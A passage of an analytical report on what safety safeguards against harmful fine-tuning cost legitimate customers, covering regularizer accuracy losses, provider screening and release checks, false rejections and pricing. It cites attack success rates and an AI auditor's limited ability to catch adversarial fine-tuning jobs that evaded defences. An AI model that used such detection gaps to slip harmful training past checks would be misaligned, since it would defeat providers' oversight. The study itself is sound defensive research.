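SLDR limits the loss of accuracy for ordinary customers by applying its safety repair only to requests that look harmful. After ordinary fine-tuning, it trains a small repair on two of the model's layers, and a router then checks each incoming request and decides whether to switch the repair on. Most ordinary customers' requests therefore go to the unrepaired model. When the router was removed and the repair handled every request, accuracy on AG News fell from 84.3% to 72.7%, so the repair itself substantially reduces accuracy,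 and the router avoids that loss for requests that look harmless. A company that moderates abusive messages would probably get the repaired model much of the time, and the main experiments do not cover that kind of customer.

### Safeguards that seem to improve the model

BECON hardens the model before any customer fine-tunes it, so its apparent effect on customers' accuracy depends heavily on the baseline. Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on 1,000 clean maths problems and averaged the results over three random seeds. The model with ordinary safety training reached 12.2% on GSM8K and the BECON model reached 16.0%, an apparent gain of nearly four points. In a separate comparison, a "non-immunized" model, which appears to be the model before either kind of safety training, reached 18.2%. The BECON model scored 2.2 points below that baseline, and the model with ordinary safety training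 scored about 6 points below it.

The effect varied by task. Compared with the non-immunized model, BECON scored 4.4 points higher on AG News and 0.4 lower on SST-2. It also reduced some general abilities before any customer training, by 4.6 points on ARC, a science test, and 3.7 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference. The maths scores are all very low by current standards, so they are a weak guide to what a stronger model would lose.

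Safety token regularization, which penalises changes in the model's scores for a few words common in refusals, also seems to help customers. Bach and Tran tested it by training on harmless commonsense questions and averaging accuracy over eight tests.

| LoRA rank | Ordinary LoRA | With the regularizer | Capability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 66.8% | 67.8% | −1.0 |
| 32 | 50.8% | 67.5% | −16.7 |
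| 64 | 54.8% | 70.8% | −16.0 |

The best regularized result beat the best ordinary one by 4.0 points, and tuning the learning rate might reduce that advantage further. The gap was 16 points or more at the two higher ranks, but ordinary training had gone wrong there. A customer who saw accuracy drop from 66.8% to 50.8% after raising the rank would go back to the lower rank or try a smaller learning rate. The regularizer does seem to make training more stable, since its results also varied less across repeated runs at rank 32. That is useful to a provider that trains thousands of models with one default recipe and cannot tune each job.

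A second experiment was fairer to ordinary LoRA. Bach and Tran trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on five commonsense tasks in sequence, at four different ranks. Training with the regularizer scored higher than ordinary LoRA at every rank, by 0.2 to 3.5 points.

These tests share a weakness with the AG News comparison. In the first commonsense experiment, ordinary LoRA left the attack success rate at 0.19%, so the regularizer had almost no decline in safety to prevent. In the experiment where ordinary LoRA did weaken refusals, Bach and Tran measured learning only by the loss on held-out examples. That loss rose slightly, but it is hard to tell whether a customer would notice the difference in the model's answers.

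### Reasoning models

The papers on PACT, ASCENT and safety token regularization all test ordinary chat models rather than reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The closest evidence on reasoning models comes from research on a different problem, the effects of the safety training that developers give them.

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, a Qwen chat model that other researchers had trained on worked reasoning. They trained it further for five passes on 1,000 safety examples of one of two kinds. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed thought and an immediate refusal. SafeChain gives a long chain of thought before the safe answer. The accuracy figures are averages across AIME24 (contest maths), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MATH500 (harder maths problems).

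| Model | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen chat model, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training had added 22.6 points of accuracy. DirectRefusal removed 30.9 points, leaving the model less accurate than before reasoning training. SafeChain removed 7.1 points, or about 31% of the gain, but left nearly a third of the answers harmful. The same pattern held on GPQA for two other reasoning models of the same size, except that SafeChain lowered LIMO-32B's accuracy by 8 points without making its answers any safer.

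The experiment doesn't separate the effect of learning to refuse from the effect of the examples' style. A thousand examples with short, identical thoughts might damage long reasoning even if they had nothing to do with safety. Training on harmless questions in the same style would have tested this.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, provide indirect evidence that the style of safety examples matters a great deal. They asked the model being trained to rewrite each example in its own words, keeping the original if the rewrite ran past 5,000 tokens or commented on the task instead of doing it. They then trained s1.1-7B, a smaller model of the same family, on either the original or the rewritten examples. Training on the original DirectRefusal examples cut average accuracy on four reasoning and knowledge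 tests from 57.8% to 18.5%. With the rewritten examples, accuracy was 48.7%, and the average safety score was only slightly lower, at 96.3% compared with 99.5% for the originals.

The benefit of rewriting depended on the dataset. For R1-ACT, another safety dataset, it raised accuracy from 21.1% to 42.3%, but for STAR-1 only from 40.7% to 44.1%. Even the best result was 9 points below the model's accuracy before safety training. The evaluation limited the reasoning and answer together to 5,000 tokens. A model that reasons at length may reach that limit before it answers, so some of the measured losses could reflect changes in the length of its reasoning.

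SAVeR², the method from Sun and colleagues, avoids a measurable loss by mixing ordinary maths, code and general questions into the safety training. However, its measure of the loss doesn't account for how much training on those questions alone would have improved the model.

All three studies measure safety training by the developer, so they apply to customer fine-tuning only by analogy. Such training is meant to make an unsafe model refuse, whereas a regularizer is meant to keep a safe model as it was, which should usually require a smaller change. The analogy is closest for safeguards, such as Lisa, that train on refusals during the customer's fine-tuning job. A provider using one of these on a reasoning model would have good reason to write the refusals in the model's own style and to test long reasoning separately from the customer's task.

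### The results side by side

The papers on PACT, ASCENT, SLDR, BECON and safety token regularization all report at least one result on clean data (p = 0). The main clean-data results for PACT and SLDR each cover one task on one model. Only the PACT and ASCENT papers give the starting scores needed to calculate what share of the fine-tuning gain is lost on clean data. All five papers used public datasets and open models of 30 billion parameters or fewer, not commercial models or real customers' files.

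Excluding the ASCENT paper's cruder controls, the largest share of gain lost on clean data in these five papers is 78%, for SaLoRA on maths, with both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each model had gained only 3.6 points, so the loss amounts to 14 problems out of 500. If we treat the two scores as independent, that is within sampling error for Llama and borderline for Qwen3. The table also covers SLDR, Safe LoRA and BECON, although they act before or after the customer's training run.

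| Method | Model | Task | p | Capability cost (points) | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained SFT | Qwen2.5-7B | AG News | 0 | 0.7 | 9% |
| Safe LoRA | Qwen2.5-7B | AG News | 0 | 1.7 | 22% |
| AsFT | Qwen2.5-7B | AG News | 0 | −0.4 | −5% |
| PACT | Qwen2.5-7B | AG News | 0 | 2.3 | 30% |
| SaLoRA | Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 0 | 2.8 | 78% |
| SaLoRA | Qwen3-30B-A3B | GSM8K | 0 | 2.8 | 78% |
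| Safe LoRA | Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 0 | 2.6 | 72% |
| Safe LoRA | Qwen3-30B-A3B | GSM8K | 0 | 1.4 | 39% |
| ASCENT | Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 0 | −0.6 | −17% |
| ASCENT | Qwen3-30B-A3B | GSM8K | 0 | −0.6 | −17% |
| ASCENT | Qwen3-30B-A3B | SAMSum | 0 | −0.5 | −3% |
| Lisa | Llama-3.1-8B | SST-2 | 0 | 18.7 | Unknown |
| SLDR | Llama-3.1-8B | SST-2 | 0 | 0.3 | Unknown |
| Lisa | Llama-2-7B | GSM8K | 0 | 2.3 | Unknown |
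| BECON (against the non-immunized model) | Llama-2-7B | GSM8K | 0 | 2.2 | Unknown |
| Safety token regularization | Llama-2-7B | Five commonsense tasks | 0 | −3.5 to −0.2 | Unknown |
| PACT | Qwen2.5-7B | SST-2 | 10% | 3.1 | 35% |
| Constrained SFT | Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 10% | 25.7 | 102% |
| Safe LoRA | Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 10% | 8.0 | 32% |
| AsFT | Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 10% | 1.2 | 5% |
| PACT | Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 10% | 0.8 | 3% |

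## Rejected training files, blocked models and delays

The calculations so far assume that the customer gets a customized model. If the provider rejects the training file or blocks the finished model, the customer loses the whole tuning gain. OpenAI and Microsoft say they use both data screening and release checks, so a safety regularizer's net effect on customers depends on whether it replaces these safeguards or is added to them. A regularizer that let a provider loosen its checks could leave legitimate customers better off, even if it lowered their accuracy by a point or two. If the checks stayed the same, it would help only customers whose models would fail them without it.

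### How the checks work

OpenAI first screens the training file. According to an error message quoted in the forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, OpenAI rejects a file if it "contains too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies" or tries to create outputs that do. The words "too many" suggest that OpenAI tolerates some flagged examples, but the message doesn't give a limit.

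If the file passes, OpenAI trains the model and then tests it in 13 categories. They include violence, hate, sexual content, instructions for self-harm, "propaganda" and advice that violates the company's policies. Each category has its own pass threshold, and too many failures in any one category block the model. OpenAI tells the customer which categories failed and suggests using this information to decide what to retrain. The guide does not give the thresholds or mention an appeal.

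According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed its fine-tuning platform to new organisations on 7 May 2026. It will stop accepting jobs from existing customers on 6 January 2027, which limits how long they have to try again after a rejected file or blocked model. Models that are already fine-tuned will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models.

Microsoft checks both the training file and the finished model for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. A file fails if it contains harmful content above a set severity. A model fails if it gives harmful answers too often in simulated conversations. Microsoft does not charge for a job that fails either check, and it keeps only the verdict, so its records would not show whether a file or model failed narrowly or clearly. This description covers the GPT-4o generation. Microsoft still requires safety evaluations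 before a customer can deploy a model from a paused job, according to its current fine-tuning page, which also lists GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.

Customers cannot change Microsoft's thresholds, even if they have permission to change the content filters on their deployed models. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, describes an organisation in that position. Microsoft rejected its file for violent content, with a count of 70, but the organisation needed those examples to build a classifier.

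### What customers report

Developer forums show that legitimate customers run into problems, but not how often. People mostly post when something has gone wrong, and outsiders can't inspect their data.

Developers often complain that OpenAI rejects files that its public moderation tool has passed. The developer who started *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* ran the tool on every example and found almost nothing to remove. Another developer, in *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, removed the 17 of 900 examples that the tool had flagged, and OpenAI still rejected the file. OpenAI accepted some flagged examples from a third developer. OpenAI's support staff had recommended the tool for checking files in advance, but these reports suggest that it poorly predicts whether OpenAI will accept a file.

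Microsoft's customers have had the same problem. In *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, Cohen (2024) describes cleaning a training file with OpenAI's moderation API. Microsoft still rejected the file for violence and did not say which rows were at fault. Some of the data came from films and television.

The political researcher who started the OpenAI thread had a similar problem. The researcher needed a model to classify political statements, some of them crude. Removing the crude examples would have made the new model impossible to compare with an earlier one. The researcher then tried a public benchmark of political tweets, which OpenAI also rejected. Nearly three weeks after asking for an exemption, the researcher had received no reply.

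Results also vary between models and over time. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a developer reports that OpenAI accepted a dataset for GPT-3.5 but rejected it for several newer models. OpenAI may have deliberately tightened its rules. The case in *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs* is harder to explain. A developer ran two jobs at the same time on the same data, except that one labeled the instruction messages "system" and the other labeled them "developer". One job finished and OpenAI rejected the other. Lin (2025) reports in *The provided data failed validation. contains CAPTCHA* that Microsoft's service flagged most of the images in files that had passed a month earlier.

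Release checks can go wrong too. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a developer repeated a job with the same data, settings and random seed, but the new model failed OpenAI's safety tests, which the earlier one had passed. The training data paired questions about data analysis with plans for answering them. Someone replied that OpenAI had issued an update to fix the problem and that the developer might have to wait a day or two before retrying. *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again* describes three jobs that finished training but failed because the refusal test hit internal errors on every attempt. The post cites a similar episode in February 2026 that affected several users with harmless data.

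Some rejections have little to do with safety. Hassan K (2025) complained that Microsoft had rejected about a third of a set of engineering images. The error message listed 889 files as "not an image" and 35 as too large, but only 138 as containing CAPTCHAs, faces or people. The limit was 200 skipped examples, so the content flags alone would not have stopped the job.

### What it costs to remove individual examples

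A provider can also remove the riskiest examples and train on the rest. *GradShield* does this only if a model trained on the whole file fails a test. If the model passes, the customer gets it unchanged, so most legitimate customers should lose nothing.

If the model fails, GradShield scores each example by how much training on it would make the starting model more likely to begin its answer to a harmful request with "Sure" rather than "I". It removes the examples with the highest scores and trains again. If no version of the file meets both the safety target and the task target, GradShield rejects the job.

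The researchers tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,000 ordinary examples and 100 harmful ones. ARC is a set of science exam questions.

| Task | Starting model | Whole file | Filtered file | Attack success, whole file | Attack success, filtered file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 75% | 92% | 91% | 99% | 5% |
| GSM8K | 86% | 83% | 87% | 97% | 0% |
| ARC-easy | 87% | 97% | 94% | 96% | 4% |
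| ARC-challenge | 74% | 81% | 79% | 99% | 5% |

Filtering made the models far safer and changed accuracy by one to four points. Each accuracy figure comes from 100 test questions, so the differences have standard errors of about three to six points and could all be noise. Filtering with OpenAI's public moderation tool kept accuracy within two points of the unfiltered result, but attacks still succeeded 52% to 98% of the time.

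These figures don't show what a legitimate customer would lose, because the files were about 9% harmful. If a harmless file made the model fail its safety test, GradShield would usually set its first cutoff two standard deviations above the average score, which removes about 2% of examples if the scores follow a bell curve. That may not be enough, because when Zhang and colleagues removed 20% of two harmless datasets in the DataShield experiments, Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate was still 1.3 to 4.3 times its starting level, depending on the dataset and the set of harmful requests. The two methods score examples differently, so the comparison is rough.

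Zhang and colleagues do not report task accuracy, so we don't know how removing that fifth affects it. The removal would probably affect some tasks more than others, because their method gave its highest risk scores mostly to brainstorming and open questions, and its lowest mostly to classification and extracting information. Suppose the ticket-sorting firm uploads 700 sorting examples and 300 written replies. If the 200 examples with the highest risk scores were all replies, the firm would lose two-thirds of the examples that teach the model to write.

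The best evidence on accuracy comes from a much larger dataset. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) removed the riskiest 20% of Tulu 3, a public collection of 939,343 examples for training general-purpose assistants. Compared with training on everything, training on the rest cut the success rate of one automated attack by up to 22% and largely preserved or improved scores in general knowledge, coding, maths and medicine. But about 750,000 examples remained. A firm with 1,000 examples has much less to spare, especially if the removed ones cover rare cases. The method also removed many direct coding tasks and arithmetic word problems, which some customers may want to teach.

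Filtering also takes time. GradShield's scoring takes about as long as one pass through the data, which adds 25% to a four-pass job. The 25% excludes the second training run. A job that fails once and succeeds on the second run needs about nine passes' worth of computation instead of four. DataShield took half an hour to score 10,000 examples on one GPU, while SEAL, an earlier method, took 40 hours on two.

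### Why most blocked jobs can be legitimate

A hypothetical provider runs 10,000 jobs, of which 1% are harmful. Its check catches 90% of the harmful jobs and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, so it blocks 90 harmful jobs and 495 legitimate ones. About 85% of the blocked jobs are legitimate because legitimate jobs outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1. To block no more legitimate jobs than harmful ones, the provider would have to cut its false-positive rate to about 0.9%.

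Small error rates can also add up across categories. If a safe model had a 0.4% chance of wrongly failing each of 13 tests, and the errors were independent, it would fail at least one about 5% of the time. Real errors are probably correlated, which would lower that rate.

The 90% detection rate in the example may be optimistic. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave Claude Sonnet 4 access to a customer's training file, the starting model and the fine-tuned model, and asked it to rate each job's risk from 0 to 10. They tested this auditor on eight harmful models and five harmless ones, auditing each one 20 times. The table applies the rates they measured to the same hypothetical 10,000 jobs.

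| Check | Harmful jobs caught | Legitimate jobs flagged | Harmful jobs blocked | Legitimate jobs blocked | Legitimate share of blocked jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical check | 90% | 5% | 90 | 495 | 85% |
| Auditor with all tools, strict threshold | 56.2% | 1% | 56 | 99 | 64% |
| Auditor with all tools, looser threshold | 60.1% | 5% | 60 | 495 | 89% |
| Auditor with only a standard set of harmful requests | 19.4% | 1% | 19 | 99 | 84% |

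Loosening the full auditor's threshold catches about four more harmful jobs and blocks 396 more legitimate ones. The method in the last row is the closest to a simple release check, and it misses four-fifths of the harmful jobs.

The results are a rough guide to how a real service would perform. The false-positive rates come from 100 audits of five models, so a rate of 1% means one false positive. Egler and colleagues also chose difficult cases, both harmful and harmless. All the harmful jobs had evaded existing defences, and the harmless ones included a model trained on Kashmiri, a language with little training data.

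Some of the high scores for harmless jobs were justified. The Kashmiri model occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very useful. The customer had done nothing wrong, but fine-tuning had weakened the model's safety, which a regularizer might have prevented.

### When a regularizer gets a model released

The 2024 experiments by Qi, Panda and colleagues show how much such a customer could gain. When they trained Llama-2 on harmless chat summaries, using Constrained SFT instead of ordinary fine-tuning reduced attack success from 23.4% to 3.2% and the task score from 51.7 to 50.1.

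If the release check allowed an attack success rate of up to 10%, the ordinary model would fail and the customer would be left with the starting model, which scored 25.5. The regularized model would pass, so the customer would be 24.6 points better off. It would still score 1.6 points lower than the ordinary model, but the customer could not have received the ordinary model. Training with a lower initial learning rate and no regularizer would also have passed, since it kept attack success to 3.8%, and it did not reduce the score.

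Using a regularizer for everyone is harder to justify. Let q_ord be the share of ordinary models that pass the release check, and q_reg the share of regularized models that pass. If blocked customers keep the starting model, and the chance of passing is unrelated to the size of the gain, the regularizer raises the average score only when

share of gain lost < 1 − q_ord / q_reg.

If the regularizer raises the pass rate from 95% to 99%, it is worthwhile only if it reduces the tuning gain by less than about 4%. Several methods in the earlier experiments reduced it by more than that. For customers whose pass rate would rise from 50% to 95%, the regularizer could remove up to 47% of the gain and still be worthwhile.

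A provider could instead train every model normally and use a regularizer only to retrain those that fail a check. Customers whose models pass would lose nothing, and the others would wait for a second run. This would not help customers whose files fail screening, or those whose jobs fail because the test itself malfunctions.

### Measuring rejections and delays

Four metrics would show what these problems cost legitimate customers.

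| Metric | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejection rate | Legitimate jobs blocked, divided by all legitimate jobs |
| Appeal success | Appeals that overturn a rejection, divided by all appeals filed |
| Repeat runs | Extra uploads and training runs before the first usable model |
| Days to deployment | Time from the first upload to the first usable model |

The wrongful rejection rate in the hypothetical example is 5%, because the check blocks 495 of 9,900 legitimate jobs. The 85% figure is the share of blocked jobs that are legitimate. To estimate either figure, a provider would need people to review a random sample of blocked jobs, because the automated check can't identify its own mistakes. The provider should also count rejected files, failed models and internal errors separately, since each needs a different remedy. Harmless jobs whose models did become less safe need their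 own count, because a more accurate check would still block them.

The appeal success rate should count requests that receive no answer within a set time as unsuccessful. Otherwise a provider could report a high rate by answering only the easy cases. Even then, the rate leaves out customers who give up without appealing.

The number of repeat runs reflects staff time that Microsoft's refund policy does not cover. A customer pays nothing for the failed job, but its staff still have to clean the file and try again, which was one of Cohen's complaints.

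Days to deployment should include customers who never get a usable model, or the average will improve whenever people give up. Microsoft says training takes minutes to hours, depending on the model and the data. If a job takes several days, most of the delay probably comes from queues, checks and repeat attempts. A provider should report the slowest tenth of jobs as well as the median, because a typical customer may pass at the first attempt and the median would then hide the delays other customers face.

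Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft appears to publish any of these four figures. OpenAI does publish a record of outages. One entry, *Finetuning jobs are intermittently failing* (2025), covers a partial outage of about 29 hours that December, but it does not include the number of failed jobs or how long customers waited for their models.

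## Business metrics and published prices

The cost of a two-point drop in accuracy depends on how many requests the customer's model handles and how much money each mistake loses. A customer who estimates this cost can compare it with the price of the service and the price of avoiding the drop.

### Cost per correct task

A simple measure is the cost per correct task:

cost per correct task = (training + hosting + usage + error correction) / correct outputs

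All amounts cover the same period, such as a month. Usage is the charge for the tokens the model reads and writes when it answers requests.

Suppose the ticket-sorting firm receives one million tickets a month, and rerouting a missorted ticket costs $0.50 in employee time. Suppose also that its models are as accurate as those in the AG News test, where ordinary fine-tuning scored 90.9% and PACT scored 88.6%. The prices are for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a cheap Google model, and come from Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. The firm trains on a total of about 3 million tokens over three passes through its file. Each ticket is 200 tokens long and each answer is 5. The regularized run costs 1.6 times as much as the ordinary one, assuming the provider passes on the cost of PACT's extra training time.

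| First month | Ordinary | Regularized |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 909,000 | 886,000 |
| Errors | 91,000 | 114,000 |
| Training | $9.00 | $14.40 |
| Hosting | $0 | $0 |
| Usage | $72.50 | $72.50 |
| Corrections | $45,500 | $57,000 |
| Cost per correct task | 5.0 cents | 6.4 cents |

The regularizer adds 23,000 errors, which cost $11,500 a month to correct. The extra computation costs $5.40 once. For a firm in this position, a safeguard's effect on accuracy matters far more than what it adds to the training bill.

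The starting model scored 83.2% on the same test, so without fine-tuning the firm would pay $84,000 a month for corrections. Ordinary fine-tuning saves $38,500 of that, and the regularizer reduces that saving by 30%. It reduces the gain in test score by the same share, as it always will when every error costs the same.

The result depends mostly on the assumed ticket volume and cost per error. A firm with 10,000 monthly tickets would lose $115 a month. The accuracy difference is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4 to 5.0 points, so the regularizer could be saving the firm in the original example $1,800 a month or costing it nearly $25,000.

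Cost per correct task also counts each error twice, once as a correction and once as a missing correct output. A firm that fixes every mistake may prefer to use total monthly cost, which rises by 25% here, compared with 28% for cost per correct task. Neither figure includes unnoticed errors or any benefit to the firm from a safer model.

### The price-equivalent of lost accuracy

The price-equivalent of a capability cost is the amount of money that would leave the customer indifferent between the ordinary model and the regularized one. One way to express it is as a discount:

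discount = (extra errors × cost per error) / the customer's bill

No discount would compensate the ticket-sorting firm for the extra errors. Its usage bill is $72.50 a month, so even free service would offset less than 1% of their $11,500 cost. A discount could be enough only if each error cost very little. At a tenth of a cent each, the extra errors would cost $23 a month, which a 32% discount on usage would cover.

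The other way is to price a stronger model that restores the lost accuracy. Gemini 3.8 Flash will cost $1.50 per million tokens read and $7.50 per million written once a half-price promotion ends on 31 December 2026. The firm's usage bill would then be $337.50 a month, $265 more than with Flash-Lite. Training would cost about $21 more. If a regularized 3.8 Flash sorted 90.9% of tickets correctly, the price-equivalent would be about $265 a month, because the firm would rather pay that than $11,500 in corrections. The firm would have to test whether the model reaches 90.9% on its own held-out tickets. A stronger model may not help much if the errors come from the firm's own labelling habits, which a regularizer could stop any model from learning.

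This second price should fall quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the $265 premium would shrink to about $20 in a year. The $11,500 would hardly change, because it depends on wages. Customers who can upgrade their models would therefore pay less and less to recover the accuracy they lose today.

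But the estimate covers general benchmarks, and a private sorting task may not follow the same trend. The savings also come largely from moving to newer models, so the firm would have to retrain to benefit. A regularizer may reduce the newer model's accuracy too, so the firm could regain today's accuracy for little money and still have a worse model than ordinary fine-tuning would have produced.

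Some customers fine-tune a cheap model to replace an expensive one, and a small loss of accuracy can cost them a lot of money. *Fine-tuning at Ignite 2025* (AliciaFrame, 2025), a post on Microsoft's blog, reports that Docusign more than halved its cost per document with fine-tuned models. It also reports that CoStar, which runs the property site Homes.com, chose a small Mistral model for its search because fine-tuning made it accurate enough. Microsoft picked these success stories to promote its service. But if a regularizer pushed such a model just below the accuracy its owner needs, the owner would have to return to the larger model and lose the whole saving.

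### What providers charge

Training prices are easy to find for most services, but the full cost of a customized model is harder to compare. The table gives prices that the companies listed between August and November 2026, except for Together AI, which trains and hosts open models. Its rate comes from Morph's *Together AI Pricing* (2026), a summary by another vendor. The other prices come from Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* (for its Tinker service), OpenAI's *Pricing*, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* and Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service pricing overview*.

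| Provider | Model | Training, per million tokens | Use of the tuned model, per million tokens read / written | Hosting or storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | Qwen3-8B | $0.44 | $0.195 / $0.60 | Separate storage charge |
| Together AI | Models up to 16 billion parameters, LoRA | $0.48, minimum $4 per job | Included in hosting | By the minute |
| Google Cloud | Qwen 3 8B | $4.18 | – | – |
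| Google Cloud | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $3.00 | $0.30 / $2.50 | None listed |
| Google Cloud | Gemini 3.8 Flash | $10.00 | $1.50 / $7.50 from January 2027 | None listed |
| OpenAI (existing customers only) | GPT-4.1 | $25.00 | $3.00 / $12.00 | None listed |
| OpenAI (existing customers only) | GPT-4.1 mini | $5.00 | $0.80 / $3.20 | None listed |
| AWS | Qwen3 32B, reinforcement fine-tuning | $80 per hour | $0.20 / $0.78 | $1.95 a month |
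| AWS | Llama 2 13B | $1.49 | Included in hosting | $23.50 an hour, plus $1.95 a month |
| Microsoft | GPT-4.1 family | Varies by region and contract | Varies by region and contract | By the hour, except on the Developer tier |

Hosting can cost far more than training. The hosting fee for the now-obsolete Llama 2, $23.50 an hour, comes to about $17,000 a month, more than the lost accuracy costs in the worked example. Microsoft (2024) estimated that its fixed hosting fee was cheaper than a higher price per token once a tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo handled more than about 700,000 tokens an hour. The ticket-sorting firm would use about 280,000 an hour.

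Some companies also charge more to use a tuned model than the original. At OpenAI, tuned GPT-4.1 costs 1.5 times as much per token as the standard version, and tuned GPT-4.1 mini costs twice as much. Google charges the same for both in its global region, but elsewhere it charges 1.5 times as much for some tuned models. AWS charges the same for customized Nova models as for the originals. Where there is a surcharge, customers pay it on every request, even if their regularized model has gained little accuracy from tuning.

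Microsoft offers two discounts for development work. Its Developer Training tier halves the price of training jobs that can wait for spare capacity, and customers can run up to ten of these jobs at once. *Azure OpenAI Fine Tuning is Everywhere* (davevoutila, 2025) introduced Developer deployments, which host a tuned GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1 mini free for 24 hours and are then deleted, though customers still pay for tokens. Both make it cheaper to train several versions of a model and compare them before putting one into service.

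The billing method determines who pays for a regularizer's extra computation. If the provider charges per token, a safeguard that makes training take 1.6 times as long does not change the bill unless the provider raises its rate, because the customer's file contains the same number of tokens. If the provider charges by the hour, the customer pays for the extra time, so a ten-hour reinforcement fine-tuning job at AWS would rise from $800 to $1,280.

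### Why prices do not reveal the trade-off

Google, OpenAI and Thinking Machines do not list fine-tuning with and without a safety regularizer as separate options, and their price lists give no accuracy figures for either. Measurements of the trade-off between protection and accuracy come from research papers.

Providers do offer discounts for other trade-offs. OpenAI halves the usage price of a tuned o4-mini, one of its older reasoning models, for customers who agree to share their data. Microsoft charges half price for training that can be interrupted. A provider could similarly offer a discount to customers who accept a regularizer, although the ticket-sorting example suggests that the discount would often be too small to matter.

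The closest published comparisons involve models for security work, which customers do not fine-tune themselves. OpenAI charges $12.50 per million tokens read and $75 per million written for GPT-5.6-cyber, at least three times the $4 and $20 it charges for GPT-5.6 Sol, but does not explain in its price list how their safeguards differ. Google lists "Cyber Permissive" versions of two Gemini 4 models at the same standard price as the ordinary versions, but excluded them from a promotion that refunded half the price of the ordinary versions until 30 November. Because the two companies price their security models so differently, these prices give little idea of what lighter safeguards are worth.

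AWS sells one safeguard, its Guardrails content filter, separately for about €0.26 per 1,000 units of text, according to its *Amazon Bedrock pricing*. If each ticket counted as one unit, filtering a million tickets a month would cost about €259. But the filter checks text while the model is in use and doesn't change the model's weights, so its price doesn't indicate how much a regularizer reduces accuracy.

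Comparing providers' prices does not isolate the effect of safeguards either. Google charges more than nine times as much as Thinking Machines to train the same eight-billion-parameter Qwen model. On Google's list, that model costs six times as much to train as Llama 3.1 8B, which is the same size, and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen costs more than the 32-billion-parameter one. Safeguards are unlikely to explain differences like these. Training methods, hardware, expected demand and profit margins could all contribute, and the price lists do not separate their effects.

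The cost of running a regularizer would be too small to notice among these price differences. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) estimates that training an eight-billion-parameter model with LoRA on a rented GPU costs about $0.09 per million tokens. Huynh's employer, Beam, rents out GPUs and competes with Tinker, so the estimate may be low. Even at twice that cost, a method that took 1.6 times as long would add about $0.11 per million tokens, while the two prices for training Qwen3-8B differ by $3.74.

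Price changes are no easier to interpret. Huynh reports that Tinker's training price for Qwen3-8B rose from $0.40 to $0.44 on 17 July 2026, and that Thinking Machines attributed its increases to the rising cost of computing. A customer who saw only the new price could not tell whether it reflected more expensive hardware, a new safeguard or a higher margin.

### What a provider can see in its own records

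A provider knows which customers received a regularized model and what they did next. Along with the figures on wrongful rejections and delays, these records could show whether the regularizer is hurting the business. But each of the usual business measures can change for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

| Measure | What a harmful regularizer might do | What else could cause the change |
|---|---|---|
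| Conversion: share of customers who put their tuned model into regular use | Lower it, because the model is not good enough | Hosting charges, or projects that were only experiments |
| Repeat jobs per customer | Raise it, because customers retry | Satisfied customers adding data, or cheaper training |
| Churn: share of customers who leave in a given period | Raise it | A competitor's price cut, a finished project, or a new model that needs no fine-tuning |
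| Support tickets about quality | Raise them | Poor training data, outages, or a change in who has access to support |
| Refunds | Raise them, if the provider refunds poor results | Technical failures or a change in refund policy |

Repeat jobs are the hardest to interpret, since a customer may train again whether the first model worked well or badly. A provider could separate the two cases by checking whether the customer used the first model before training the second. Refunds may not reflect the problem at all. Together AI refunds all charges for a job that fails, but a job that finishes with a slightly worse model does not count as failed.

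Support tickets and churn also depend on what customers know. A firm with no ordinary model for comparison may blame its own data for a loss of capability or never notice it, so even a substantial loss might produce no complaints.

Comparing customers before and after the provider introduces a regularizer would not solve this, because providers often change their models and prices in the same months, and the customers change too. Comparing customers who accept an optional regularizer with those who decline it would be worse, since customers with sensitive or unusual tasks would probably be the most likely to decline.

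### A randomized trial

A provider could properly measure what customers lose to a safety regularizer by running a two-stage trial. It would invite customers whose files had passed screening and who had at least 1,000 held-out examples. The invitation would explain what the regularizer does, that participants might receive a model trained with or without it, and that they could leave at any time. Each participant would pay for one of the two training runs, and the provider would pay for the other.

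In the first stage, the provider trains both models on each customer's file, choosing the settings for each method separately, and scores them on the same held-out examples. Each customer's ordinary run serves as its baseline, so this stage needs no random assignment. At the prices in the table, a second run on 3 million tokens costs about $1 to $75. If the measured capability losses had a standard deviation of five points across customers, a sample of 200 customers would have an 80% chance of detecting an average loss of one point. It would also give a first estimate of how much the worst-affected tenth lose.

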